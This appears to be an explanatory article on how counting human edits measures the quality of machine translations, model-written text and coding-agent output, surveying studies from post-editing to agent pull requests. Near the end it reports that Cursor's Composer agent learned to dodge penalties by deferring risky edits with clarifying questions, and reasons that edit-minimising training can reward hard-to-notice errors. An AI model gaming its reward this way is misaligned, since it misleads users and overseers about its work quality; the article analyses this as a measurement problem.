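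*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) reports that later results also conflict, sometimes within a single study. Its own experiment suggests that a draft's vocabulary persists through editing better than its sentence structure. GPT-5 translated a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a prompt that asked only for a translation and once with a prompt that also asked for varied vocabulary, natural French and no constructions copied from English. Twelve master's students then edited the drafts, six for each.

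The second draft had 5.6 percent more lexical variety than the first, and after editing the gap was still 5.5 percent. The second draft also departed further from the English sentence structure, but that difference was no longer significant after editing. Anchoring doesn't have to impoverish a text, since students who started from a draft with richer vocabulary also finished with a richer translation.

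Readers may or may not mind these traces. Less variety can be an advantage in a technical manual, where a part should have the same name on every page. Fiederer and O'Brien (2009) had people rate human and edited German translations of sentences from a software manual. Koponen reports that the edited versions scored higher for accuracy and very slightly higher for clarity, but lower for style. The raters chose the human version as their favourite 63 percent of the time.

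Other readers judged edited translations more favourably. Toral describes a 2015 study by Bowker and Buitrago Ciro in which 49 percent of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada preferred an edited translation of library information, 42 percent a human translation and 9 percent the raw machine output. In the 2013 experiment, crowd workers favoured the edited sentences, and Autodesk's reviewers had flagged fewer mistakes in edited texts than in human ones. An editor biased by a draft can therefore still produce a good translation. The draft may prevent more errors than it introduces, since people also make mistakes when translating from scratch.

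### What the biases do to the score

A good finished text does not make the edit count a good measure of the draft. If each error takes one edit to fix, then:

observed edit rate = (share of errors found × number of errors + optional edits) ÷ length

Suppose a 100-word draft has 10 errors and the editor makes 2 optional edits. If the editor finds and corrects 9 of the errors, the edit rate is (9 + 2) ÷ 100, or 11 percent. If the editor finds only 5, it is 7 percent. In both cases, the rate of edits the draft needed is 10 percent.

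| Invented 100-word draft | Errors | Errors found | Optional edits | Observed edit rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten errors, mostly obvious | 10 | 9 | 2 | 11% | 1 |
| Ten errors, better hidden | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7% | 5 |
| Six errors, all obvious | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8% | 0 |

The draft with better-hidden errors gets the best score of the three, even though its editor leaves five errors in the finished work (escaped defects). It scores better than a draft that started with only six errors and ended with none.

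Under-correction doesn't always change how systems rank. If editors find 70 percent of the errors in every draft and make the same number of optional edits, all the rates shift but their order stays the same. The order can change when one system's errors are harder to see than another's. Averaging over more editors won't fix this, because it only removes differences between editors, and most of them can miss a well-hidden error.

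The two French drafts of the editorial are a real example. Two experienced translators marked 31 errors in the plainer draft and 24 in the more idiomatic one. Scourneau and De Faria Pires count missed errors as a kind of edit, but the edit figures below exclude them. Every row except the first shows an average per student.

| | Plainer draft | More idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
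| Edits made | 36 | 21 |
| Errors missed | 15 (49%) | 17 (71%) |
| Errors successfully corrected | 9 (31%) | 4 (15%) |

The idiomatic draft had 23 percent fewer errors but received 40 percent fewer edits. By edit count it was much better, but the students who used it missed slightly more errors. The translators who marked the drafts also considered some of its errors more serious.

One English sentence was about a war that had "horrified European populations". In the idiomatic draft, the war shocked *les opinions publiques* ("public opinion"), with no mention of Europe. Three of the six students did not restore the missing word, perhaps because the French phrase is so natural.

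The study used only one text and six students per draft, so differences between the students could explain some of the gap. The students also had little training in post-editing. But the direction of the result is worrying, because developers are trying to make drafts more fluent, and a fluent sentence gives an editor less reason to look at the source.

### Who edits, and under what instructions

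The share of errors found also depends on the editor. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 specialists in the field, who mostly knew the material because they were editing abstracts of their own publications. The other had four people from a translation programme, whom the researchers call translators, although they include linguists and students. The researchers told both groups to make the text clear and acceptable for a French-language journal.

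The specialists changed far more, whichever system had produced the draft.

| HTER | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 13.8 | 19.7 | 24.4 |
| Translators | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

Both groups ranked the three systems in the same order, and a detailed annotation of errors produced the same ranking. But the translators' score for eTranslation, the weakest system, was lower than the specialists' score for DeepL, the strongest. As in NIST's tests, comparing two systems is fair only if the same people edit the output of both.

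Minder and colleagues then examined 24 abstracts that both groups had edited and classified what each had done with the drafts.

| Number of cases | Specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Error changed but not properly fixed | 30 | 33 |
| Error left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text replaced with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text made wrong | 33 | 26 |

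The translators left nearly twice as many errors uncorrected as the specialists and made half as many harmless changes to correct text. Both differences lowered their edit rate, but only the second is desirable. The drafts scored 62 out of 100, the translators' finished texts 78, and the specialists' 87.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have edited so little because they followed the profession's usual guidelines, which tell editors to make only necessary changes, or because they didn't know the field well enough to recognise a wrong term. Following the guidelines would explain the missing optional edits, and not knowing the field would explain the missed errors. Specialists editing their own abstracts also have stronger views on the wording than anyone else would.

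Instructions can therefore reduce optional edits, as GALE's coaching did, but they can't supply the knowledge needed to find an error. Telling editors that good editors change little may even make matters worse, because it gives them a reason to leave doubtful phrases alone. Geneva's students received the opposite instruction, to produce publishable work, and still missed half the errors.

### Paying by the edit

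Payment can also push editors either way. Koponen reports that companies often pay post-editors by the hour or on a scale like the one for translation memories, which store a company's past translations. With translation memories, a translator earns less for a sentence that closely resembles a stored one, because there should be less to change. The equivalent for machine drafts is to base pay on edit distance, a count of the changes between the draft and the finished text. Koponen objects that the number of changes may not reflect the effort involved.

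A translator can't affect how closely a new sentence resembles a stored one, because that is known before the work starts. The distance between a draft and its corrected version is known only afterwards, and it depends on what the editor chose to do. If editors earn more for making more changes, replacing "weekly" with "every week" pays better than checking a pressure that turns out to be right. Fixing the wrong pressure would also earn no more than fixing the clumsy verb, since each changes a single word.

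A flat rate per word removes the reward for optional edits, but editors can then earn more per hour by checking less. Hourly pay removes both incentives, although it rewards working slowly and requires the company to trust the timings. These are predictions from the incentives, since none of the experiments here varied how editors were paid. But they are reason enough not to use the same edit count to pay editors and to judge the drafts.

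### Highlighting likely errors

One way to reduce under-correction is to show editors where to look. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. They edited social media posts and medical abstracts that an openly available neural system had translated.

Twenty-four of the translators did the main editing, in four groups of six, with three for each language in every group. The researchers first timed everyone on a practice task, so that each group had a similar mix of fast and slow editors. One group saw plain drafts. The other three saw highlights on likely errors, which came from different places:

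- changes that at least two of three earlier professional editors had made to the same draft
- a quality estimation program trained on errors that people had marked
- the translation system's own uncertainty about each word

The remaining translators were the six earlier editors and twelve people who checked a sample of the finished work. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a verb with the opposite meaning.

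| Source of the highlights | Text changed, Italian | Text changed, Dutch | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | 98 | 101 | 44% |
| Earlier editors | 12% | 10% | 44 | 120 | 63% |
| Trained program | 16% | 9% | 99 | 134 | 60% |
| System's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 119 | 84 | 60% |

The columns for errors left show the average number per translator in the checked sample, major and minor errors combined. The raw drafts had 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

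No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Speed depended much more on the individual editor, and the effect of highlights varied with the type of text. Compared with their own speed on a later task without highlights, two-thirds of the editors were slower on the medical abstracts and two-thirds were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors may stop to check a highlighted medical term, while a stylistic fault in a post is quick to fix.

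Highlights more than doubled the amount of text that Italian editors changed but reduced it by about a third for Dutch editors. The Italian results are especially problematic for measuring quality by counting edits. Working from the same draft, editors without highlights changed 5 percent of the text and left 98 errors, while editors with the trained program's highlights changed 16 percent and left 99.

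Highlighting text can also make editors more likely to change it. Dutch editors who saw the earlier editors' highlights were 4.3 times as likely to change highlighted text as other text. Editors who saw no highlights changed the same passages 2.6 times as often as other text. The highlights did mark troublesome passages, but part of their apparent accuracy came from editors responding to them.

The planted errors give the clearest sign of a benefit, because a swapped number is indisputably wrong. But not all of the improvement can come from highlights pointing at the error. The earlier editors' highlights didn't cover one wrong acronym in either language, yet 58 percent of the editors who saw those highlights fixed it, compared with none of those who worked without highlights. With six editors in each group, a few careful people can make a large difference.

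Most of the translators did not think the highlights helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Some noticed that the highlights missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, which is probably the right response.

### Planted errors and second readers

Planted errors can also correct the score. If an editor fixes 4 of 8 planted errors, we can estimate that the same editor finds about half of the real ones. Five real repairs would then imply about 10 real errors in the draft:

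estimated errors in the draft = real errors repaired ÷ share of planted errors fixed

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. In *QE4PE*, among the editors who worked without highlights, everyone removed an invented addition, one in six caught a pair of swapped numbers, and nobody fixed some of the wrong acronyms. A tester who planted only additions would conclude that editors miss nothing. Someone also has to decide which of the editor's other changes were repairs and which were optional, and remove any remaining planted errors before anyone relies on the text.

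A second reader can find errors directly. At eBay, the second editor's version revealed 270 mistakes that the first editor's edit count did not show. In the 2006 experiment on HTER, the checkers worked without seeing the machine's drafts, which protected them from the same anchoring. But they had only English text, and a checker needs the source to find an error such as a wrong pressure.

Two people who check the same draft independently can also provide an estimate of what both missed. If one finds 6 errors, the other finds 5, and 3 are the same, then the second person found half of the first person's errors. If that is the second person's usual rate, 5 errors found implies 10 in total:

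estimated errors = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Together they found 8, so about 2 remain. The method assumes that the two people find errors independently. Fluent drafts break that assumption because both people find the obvious errors and miss the well-hidden ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The second person also must not see the first person's corrections, or the corrected text will anchor them as another draft would.

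A language model would be a cheaper second reader, but it may make many optional edits. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compares people and language models as editors of human translations. The people changed 52 percent of the segments, and the models changed between 87 and 99 percent. People were also slightly more likely to revise wording that followed the source closely, whereas the models more often rewrote freer passages. The models came from the open Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families, and stronger models may make fewer changes. With models like the ones tested, a person would still have to check the edits to see which ones corrected an error.

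## 2022 to 2026: editing model-written text and code suggestions

People who edit a language model's email, report or code usually have more freedom than translators, whose source text determines what the finished version has to mean. They can reorder paragraphs, paste in a passage from another document, delete the draft and start again, or ask the model for a new one. Edit counts designed for single translated sentences measure these actions poorly. Researchers studying prose have responded with new ways to calculate the distance between a draft and its edited version, while those studying code have mostly tracked what happens to a suggestion after a programmer accepts it.

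### Moving and pasting

Moving a paragraph takes a few seconds, whatever its length. Levenshtein distance, the standard count of inserted, deleted and substituted characters, treats the move as deleting every character and typing it again. Translation Edit Rate (TER) counts a move as one edit, but it counts each word the editor pastes in from elsewhere as a separate edit.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, proposed a distance that makes both actions cheap. It uses Lempel-Ziv 77 (LZ77), a method for compressing files, which goes through a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier in the text, or a single new character if there is no match. The distance from a draft S to an edited version T is:

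d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

LZ is the number of phrases, and S | T is the draft followed by a marker and the edited version. The distance is therefore the number of phrases that the marker and edited version add.

In this invented example, the draft has six sentences, A to F, and each sentence counts as one character.

| Edited version | Phrases added | Compression distance | Levenshtein distance |
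|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF (unchanged) | marker, ABCDEF | 2 | 0 |
| DEFABC (halves swapped) | marker, DEF, ABC | 3 | 6 |
| ABCXYZ (second half rewritten) | marker, ABC, X, Y, Z | 5 | 3 |

Levenshtein distance is twice as large for swapping a text's two halves as for writing three new sentences. Compression distance is larger for the new sentences, which most editors would also consider more work.

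To test the compression distance, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024, answer 200 French accounting questions without reference material. Four people with accounting expertise each corrected all 200 answers, using an expert's text on each question, and the researchers timed them. Because the editors could paste from the expert's text, the researchers calculated each distance twice, once from the draft alone and once from the draft with the expert's text attached. Attaching the text allows the compression distance to count pasted passages as copies.

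| Correlation with editing time | Draft alone | Draft with expert's text |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Without the expert's text, the compression distance is barely better than Levenshtein distance. Attaching the text improves the compression distance but makes Levenshtein distance worse, because Levenshtein distance counts every unused part of the text as a deletion. The fairest comparison uses each measure's best correlation with editing time, 0.81 for the compression distance and 0.68 for Levenshtein distance, which means they account for about 66 and 46 percent of the variation in time. TER's figures may be low partly because it divides by length, while the times were for whole answers and long answers tend to take longer.

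Devatine and Abraham also tested the distances on 1,047 machine-translated segments that five translators had corrected in a program with no direct support for moving blocks of text. Both distances correlated with editing time at 0.55 to 0.73, depending on the translator. The new distance therefore helps mainly when editors move or paste text, and a company must know the source of the pasted text to get the full benefit.

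### Predicting the time to correct

Another approach is to predict correction time from the edits. Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) did this for grammar correction in *Time Is Effort*, with help from Scribendi, an editing company. They ran 5,789 English sentences from two standard tests through two automatic grammar correctors from 2019 and 2020. Eight professional editors then corrected the original sentences and both sets of machine output, making as few changes as possible, which produced 17,367 timed corrections. A different editor handled each version of a sentence.

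The editors averaged 31.2 seconds on an original sentence and about 27 on a machine-corrected one, so the correctors saved them only 12 to 14 percent of the time. The editors still had to read each sentence and decide whether anything was wrong.

The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicts the time from the sentence's length, the number of words changed, whether it needed any change, and the number of edits of each of 24 types, such as verb tense or punctuation. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. The average error was 19 seconds, more than half the time a typical sentence took. The model might be useful for estimating the total time for a long document, but not the time for a single sentence.

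Sorting the edits by grammatical type added very little. A version of the model with only three broad categories (missing, unnecessary and wrong words) reached 0.559. Among the 24 types, rewriting had the largest effect on the predicted time, followed by punctuation, and spelling had a much smaller effect. These effects depend on how much the number of edits of each type varies between sentences, so they don't measure how long each edit takes.

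Vadehra and colleagues also used the predicted times to rank grammar correctors and compared the results with people's rankings. The correlation should be negative, because better-ranked correctors should have lower predicted times. In two comparisons of six correctors each, the rank correlations were −0.96 and −0.71. But the correlation was 0.48 in a comparison of twelve correctors and 0.18 in one of fifteen newer systems, both in the wrong direction. Ranking by a plain edit rate showed the same pattern.

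One reason is that the researchers measured the edits against corrections people had written in advance, as TER does. In the comparison of newer systems, people preferred the versions by GPT-3.5 and human editors, which contained two to three times as many edits as the others. Those extra improvements look like mistakes when they are measured against more cautious corrections.

### Counting facts for more than wording

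Grammatical labels also don't show whether the editor had to look anything up. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that puts an experiment's temperature at 273 K when it was 298 K. The correction changes two characters, but the editor may have to check the laboratory's records to make it.

Their "knowledge-aware" editing distance takes this into account. A language model lists the edits that turn the draft into the final version, then adds up points for each:

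- 3 points for adding or changing a "complex entity", which is something that needs checking or exact recall, such as a name, a technical term or a precise number
- 1 point for adding or changing a "simple entity", such as a common noun
- 0 to 2 points for the wording that connects them, with 2 for a substantial rewrite

In the invented pump manual, changing 60 bar to 16 bar would count for 3 points, and changing "Realise" to "Run" would count for 1 or 2. Fang and colleagues also want the distance to reflect changes in how strong a claim is, such as replacing "state-of-the-art" with "competitive" or adding that a result holds only under certain conditions.

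The score depends on the language model listing the edits correctly. Even the example in the researchers' instructions to the model wrongly adds a point for changing "protein" to "The protein", when the draft already has "The protein".

Fang and colleagues tested the distance on CoAuthor, a 2022 collection of writing logs that records how and when people revised a model's suggestions. The new distance correlated with editing time at 0.686, compared with 0.587 for Levenshtein distance and 0.582 for the compression distance. This is a moderate improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the points from the effect of having a model divide the changes into meaningful edits. Testing a version that gave every edit one point would separate them.

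Weighting facts more heavily also makes the distance more sensitive to errors the editor misses. If the editor overlooks the wrong pressure, the distance comes out 3 points too low, whereas an ordinary count of edits would be too low by only 1.

### Accepted code and surviving code

A tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next few lines of code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. This allows a simpler measure, the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Persistence is how much of the accepted code remains some time later.

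*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), an early study of Copilot, found that programmers' ratings of their own productivity correlated more closely with the acceptance rate than with persistence. This is surprising, because accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke and the programmer can delete it a moment later. The researchers were surprised too, but decided that the result made sense because "Coding is not typing". A suggestion can help by giving the programmer a starting point, even if little of it survives.

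That result concerns the Copilot of 2022 and programmers' own impressions, which may be as unreliable as translators' impressions of their speed.

### What happened to accepted suggestions

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, July 2026) provides a much more detailed record. The data came from an extension to the code editor VS Code that saved the file whenever the programmer paused for a second. The researchers followed 5,831 suggestions that 1,141 programmers had accepted, and extracted 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit. Three-quarters of the pairs were in Python, and the rest were in JavaScript or TypeScript. The suggestions came from 20 models released between 2024 and early 2025, so they are older than the coding models of late 2026.

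A language model sorted the edits into categories, and it agreed with human raters on 94 percent of a sample.

| Kind of edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improving its quality | 14% | Fixing syntax or adding a comment |
| Customizing it | 10% | Renaming a variable |
| Removing it | 9% | Deleting the suggestion or disabling it |

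The 56 percent does not mean that more than half of the edits fixed faults, since programmers keep building on code after they accept it. Edits to what the code does came later on average than the other kinds. Some were presumably repairs, and others added features that nobody had asked the model for. Changes to a translation's meaning are usually corrections, because a translation has to match a fixed source. With code, the longer researchers wait before comparing versions, the more new work they count as correction.

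To measure how much of each suggestion survived, Liang and colleagues calculated:

share remaining = 1 − (characters removed + characters replaced) ÷ length of the suggestion

Programmers tended either to keep a suggestion almost whole or to delete it completely, so the results had two peaks. They abandoned 31 percent of suggestions within the first 15 minutes. The first edit was a removal in 21 percent of cases, and some programmers tried to adapt the code before giving up on it. In 36 percent of cases, programmers' additions made up less than 5 percent of the final code.

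The gap between the peaks may be somewhat exaggerated. To make sure they were still looking at the same code, the researchers dropped versions that differed too much from the suggestion, except for complete deletions. That rule could have removed some heavily rewritten suggestions, which belong between the peaks. The study also covers only accepted suggestions, so it excludes the time programmers spent reading the ones they rejected.

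### Scoring a discarded draft

An average describes edits badly when programmers either keep a suggestion whole or delete it. Suppose they keep six of a tool's ten suggestions unchanged and delete the other four. The average change is 40 percent, but no single suggestion changed by close to that much. Another tool, whose ten suggestions each need 40 percent of their code rewritten, would have the same average, even though it leaves programmers with ten suggestions to repair rather than four pieces of code to write from scratch.

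Edit distances also give deleted drafts misleading scores. Levenshtein distance counts every deleted character, although a programmer can delete ten lines as quickly as one. The compression distance scores deletions too low. If an editor deletes the whole six-sentence draft in the earlier example, only the marker remains, and the distance is 1. If the editor leaves the draft unchanged, the distance is 2, so a discarded draft scores better than one that needed no editing.

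The real cost of a discarded draft is the time spent judging it plus the time spent doing the work without it. Over many tasks:

average time = J + (1 − q) × F + q × W

J is the time to judge a draft, q is the share of drafts discarded, F is the time to fix a draft the user keeps, and W is the time to do the task from scratch. Suppose judging takes 1 minute and working from scratch takes 10.

| Invented tool | Share discarded | Time to fix a kept draft | Average time per task |
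|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| B | 60% | 0 minutes | 7 minutes |

Tool A saves more time than tool B, because a discarded draft takes 11 minutes in total, a minute longer than working without a draft. Someone who measured only the edits to kept drafts would choose tool B, because its kept drafts need no fixing.

If nobody has recorded the times, reports should at least give the share of drafts that users discarded alongside the edits to those they kept. Fang and colleagues do something similar for writing suggestions, using a language model with a checklist to judge whether a writer would accept each one. When the models had no access to earlier interactions, GPT-5.1's suggestions had the higher acceptance rate (17.6 percent, against 14.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but Gemini's had the lower, and therefore better, editing distance (9.2 against 11.3).

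A draft that the programmer deletes can still be useful if it showed them how to approach the problem. The remaining work should then go faster than starting from scratch, but evaluators can detect this only by timing the work. Users can also reject a draft by asking for another instead of editing it. In a study of about 1,000 Google programmers, cited by Liang and colleagues, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that programmers edited the code directly after 62 percent of the changes they accepted from an assistant and gave the assistant a new instruction after 12 percent. Timing should therefore run from the first draft until the user has an acceptable result, including any further drafts.

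### Training on user edits

Edits also show developers what users wanted instead of the draft, without paid ratings. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits. It aims to minimise the total edits a user makes over many drafts, measured by Levenshtein distance in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

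Their method, CIPHER, learns from users' edits without retraining the model. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference behind it, such as "bullet points", and the system stores the description. For each new draft, the system looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and adds them to the model's instructions.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 rounds of writing emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER reduced edits by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for a Wikipedia page. GPT-4 first checked whether the draft met this preference, because without that step it always edited the draft, even a satisfactory one. But it was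 not told to check the facts, so a false summary in bullet points could count as needing no correction.

Inferring what a user wants from their edit is also difficult. Liang and colleagues gave models a code suggestion and the programmer's first edit to it, and asked them to predict the final code. On 15 problems written for the test, 71 percent of the leading models' errors came from reverting the programmer's edit to the original suggestion.

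*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to retrain the model itself and compares three ways of doing so. A user editing the pump manual might change "Realise" to "Run" but overlook the 60 bar figure.

| What the model learns to do | Effect on the wrong pressure |
|---|---|
| Imitate the edited text | The model learns to write 60 bar |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | Both contain 60 bar, so the comparison doesn't discourage it |
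| Write drafts that need fewer edits | The error costs nothing |

Misra and colleagues recognise that users may only partly improve a draft, and give this as a reason for using the comparison between the draft and the edited version. Their method trains several models in different ways and, during use, increasingly chooses the one whose drafts get the fewest edits. It did better than any single approach on two tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues' experiments, again with simulated users. In their theory, however, the ideal model stays close to the original and produces drafts that users edit little, so an error that no user would correct does not count as a flaw.

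An edit count misses the errors that users overlook, so training can lower the count by making errors either rarer or harder to notice. Suppose a model can't read the pressure in a scanned manual. If it leaves a gap, the user must make one edit to fill it. If it guesses, and half of its guesses are right and users notice half of the wrong ones, the average is 0.25 edits. Training to minimise edits would favour guessing, even though a quarter of the manuals would go out with the wrong pressure.

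Neither Gao and colleagues nor Misra and colleagues tested for this, because both measured success by edits. Some related evidence comes from the company Cursor, which described in March 2026 how it retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reports that the agent's edits became 2.28 percent more likely to persist and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

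But Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that the agent began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since "it wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write". It made fewer and fewer edits until the company noticed and changed the reward.

Cursor could catch this because a falling number of edits is easy to see. An error that nobody notices stays in the code, so it would look like an improvement by the same measure. Researchers could test for this directly by giving the model tasks with known answers before and after training on edits, having people correct its drafts, and counting both the edits and the errors people missed.

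## 2025 and 2026: repairing the work of coding agents

A coding agent takes a description of a bug or a missing feature, works through the project's files on its own and returns a complete pull request. This draft is much larger than a few suggested lines, and people often repair it in public. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores every commit (a saved set of changes with an author and a date). Researchers can use these commits to see what changed between the first version of a pull request and the version a maintainer merged.

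### Changes before merging

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same 157 projects. The Claude Code pull requests were made between the agent's release in February 2025 and the end of April.

| | With Claude Code | Without |
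|---|---|---|
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
| Share of merged pull requests changed first | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| Later commits, where there were any (median) | 2 | 2 |
| Lines changed later, relative to the first version (median) | 94.3% | 121.1% |
| Time to merge (median) | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Only the difference in the share merged was statistically significant. As the second column shows, developers change their own pull requests nearly as often as agent-written ones, because revision is a normal part of getting code merged. The 45.1 percent is therefore not a measure of how many drafts were faulty.

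The researchers read the changes to the 214 revised agent pull requests. Bug fixes appeared in 48 percent of them, documentation changes in 29 percent, restructuring in 27 percent and style corrections in 23 percent. New features appeared in 15 percent, though these are hard to call corrections. In one pull request, somebody changed the version number from "3.0.0-alpha01" to "3.0.0-alpha02", which the agent had not done. In another, the agent's code only gave a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the failure fatal. Both edits are small, but the second required somebody to think about what the program would do next with a damaged file.

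Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unchanged if it had only one commit. A developer can ask Claude Code for three rounds of corrections before opening the pull request and still submit a single commit, so the count misses those corrections. A pull request that already had two commits when the developer opened it would count as revised even if nothing changed afterward. The figures therefore describe what happened after submission, and the agent's first draft may have needed far more work than they indicate.

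### Fixes after merging

Some errors that are still present at the merge are fixed in later pull requests. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for these fixes in popular projects that had merged work from five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) up to July 2025.

The researchers first counted an agent's pull request as needing a fix if a later bug fix edited one of the same files within 30 days, which gave a share of 22.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, then read each pair and judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one. The model agreed with a human annotator about as well as two human annotators had agreed with each other, and its judgments reduced the share to 4.5 percent. Matching by file alone therefore gives a share about five times too high.

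Over the same period, 3.68 percent of the agents' pull requests and 2.34 percent of the human ones received a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents probably let more errors through than humans did, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Both percentages are minimums, since the search missed late fixes, fixes made in other files and faults nobody had noticed.

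When an agent did the original work, the same agent opened 69.6 percent of the fixes, a person opened 27.4 percent, and a different agent opened the rest. People opened 89.1 percent of the fixes to human work. An agent's share of the fixes to its own work ranged from 59 percent for Codex to 95 percent for Copilot. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own work.

GitHub's authorship records show who wrote a fix, but they don't measure all the human work behind it. A user may have reported the fault, and a developer may have traced it and told the agent what to change, but GitHub lists neither of them as the author. A repair with no human edits can therefore still take a few hours of someone's time.

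### When nobody looks

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite two studies that make low edit counts look less reassuring. Duma and colleagues (2026) found no recorded human review for 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests. Some people read code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower. But an unread pull request receives no edits and no editing time, so it gets the best possible score on measures of correction effort.

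In the other study, Rahman and Shihab (2026) found that people and agents modify agent-written code less often than human-written code. But when they do modify it, they more often correct it than adapt it to new needs, which is not true of human-written code. Agent-written code would therefore look better if all later changes were counted, but might not if only corrections were.

The evidence that light review lets errors through is mixed. Across all projects, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer review comments and slightly less review time. Within a single project, however, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a pull request with ten times as many comments had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, while review time made no significant difference. Presumably reviewers comment more on difficult changes, which are also more likely to go wrong.

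The number of commits before the merge was a stronger predictor of later fixes. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix after the merge. Errors can evidently remain even after heavy correction before the merge.

### Forty-two minutes

Commits can't show how long a repair took. A *Research Update* from August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the time to fix, meaning the human time needed to bring an agent's output to an acceptable state. METR staff gave an agent 18 issues (written requests to fix or add something) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had resolved these issues in an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with basic tools for editing files and running commands.

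The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time on average. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests closely and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
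| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these five problems. METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes if it had failed. The original work took 1.3 hours, so about a third of the job remained when a pull request passed the tests and about three-fifths when it failed.

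METR's staff estimated how long each repair would take by comparing the pull request with the maintainer's finished version. Nobody made the repairs, and the staff describe their estimates as very rough. The 26-minute figure is based on four pull requests. The finished version also showed them what was missing, which a maintainer with only the agent's draft would have to work out. If they didn't allow for that extra time, the estimates are too low.

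However, both projects have unusually strict standards for tests and documentation, so the same code might need less work before a company could use it in an internal tool. The estimates also apply to one early-2025 model that had a single attempt, so they are not a reliable guide to how much effort it takes to repair the work of later agents.

### Asking maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers judged code written by agents. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that scores code by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written them. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

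The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that their projects had already merged. They would have merged only 68 percent, or about 32. Some of the difference is probably due to taste, and some may be due to standards that have changed since the original merges. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on new code.

If maintainers turn down a third of good human work, it seems unfair to count every rejection against the agent. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 68 percent. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60 percent of issues and maintainers would merge its work on 30 percent, the raw gap is 30 points. Dividing 30 by 0.68 raises the merge rate to 44 percent and shrinks the gap to 16 points.

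In METR's results, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Working backwards from those figures, one can estimate that the agents passed the tests on somewhat under 60 percent of issues and that maintainers would have merged their work on between 20 and 25 percent. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject sound agent code for incidental reasons as often as they reject sound human code. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Anyone who wants to know how often maintainers will merge agent code needs the raw figure.

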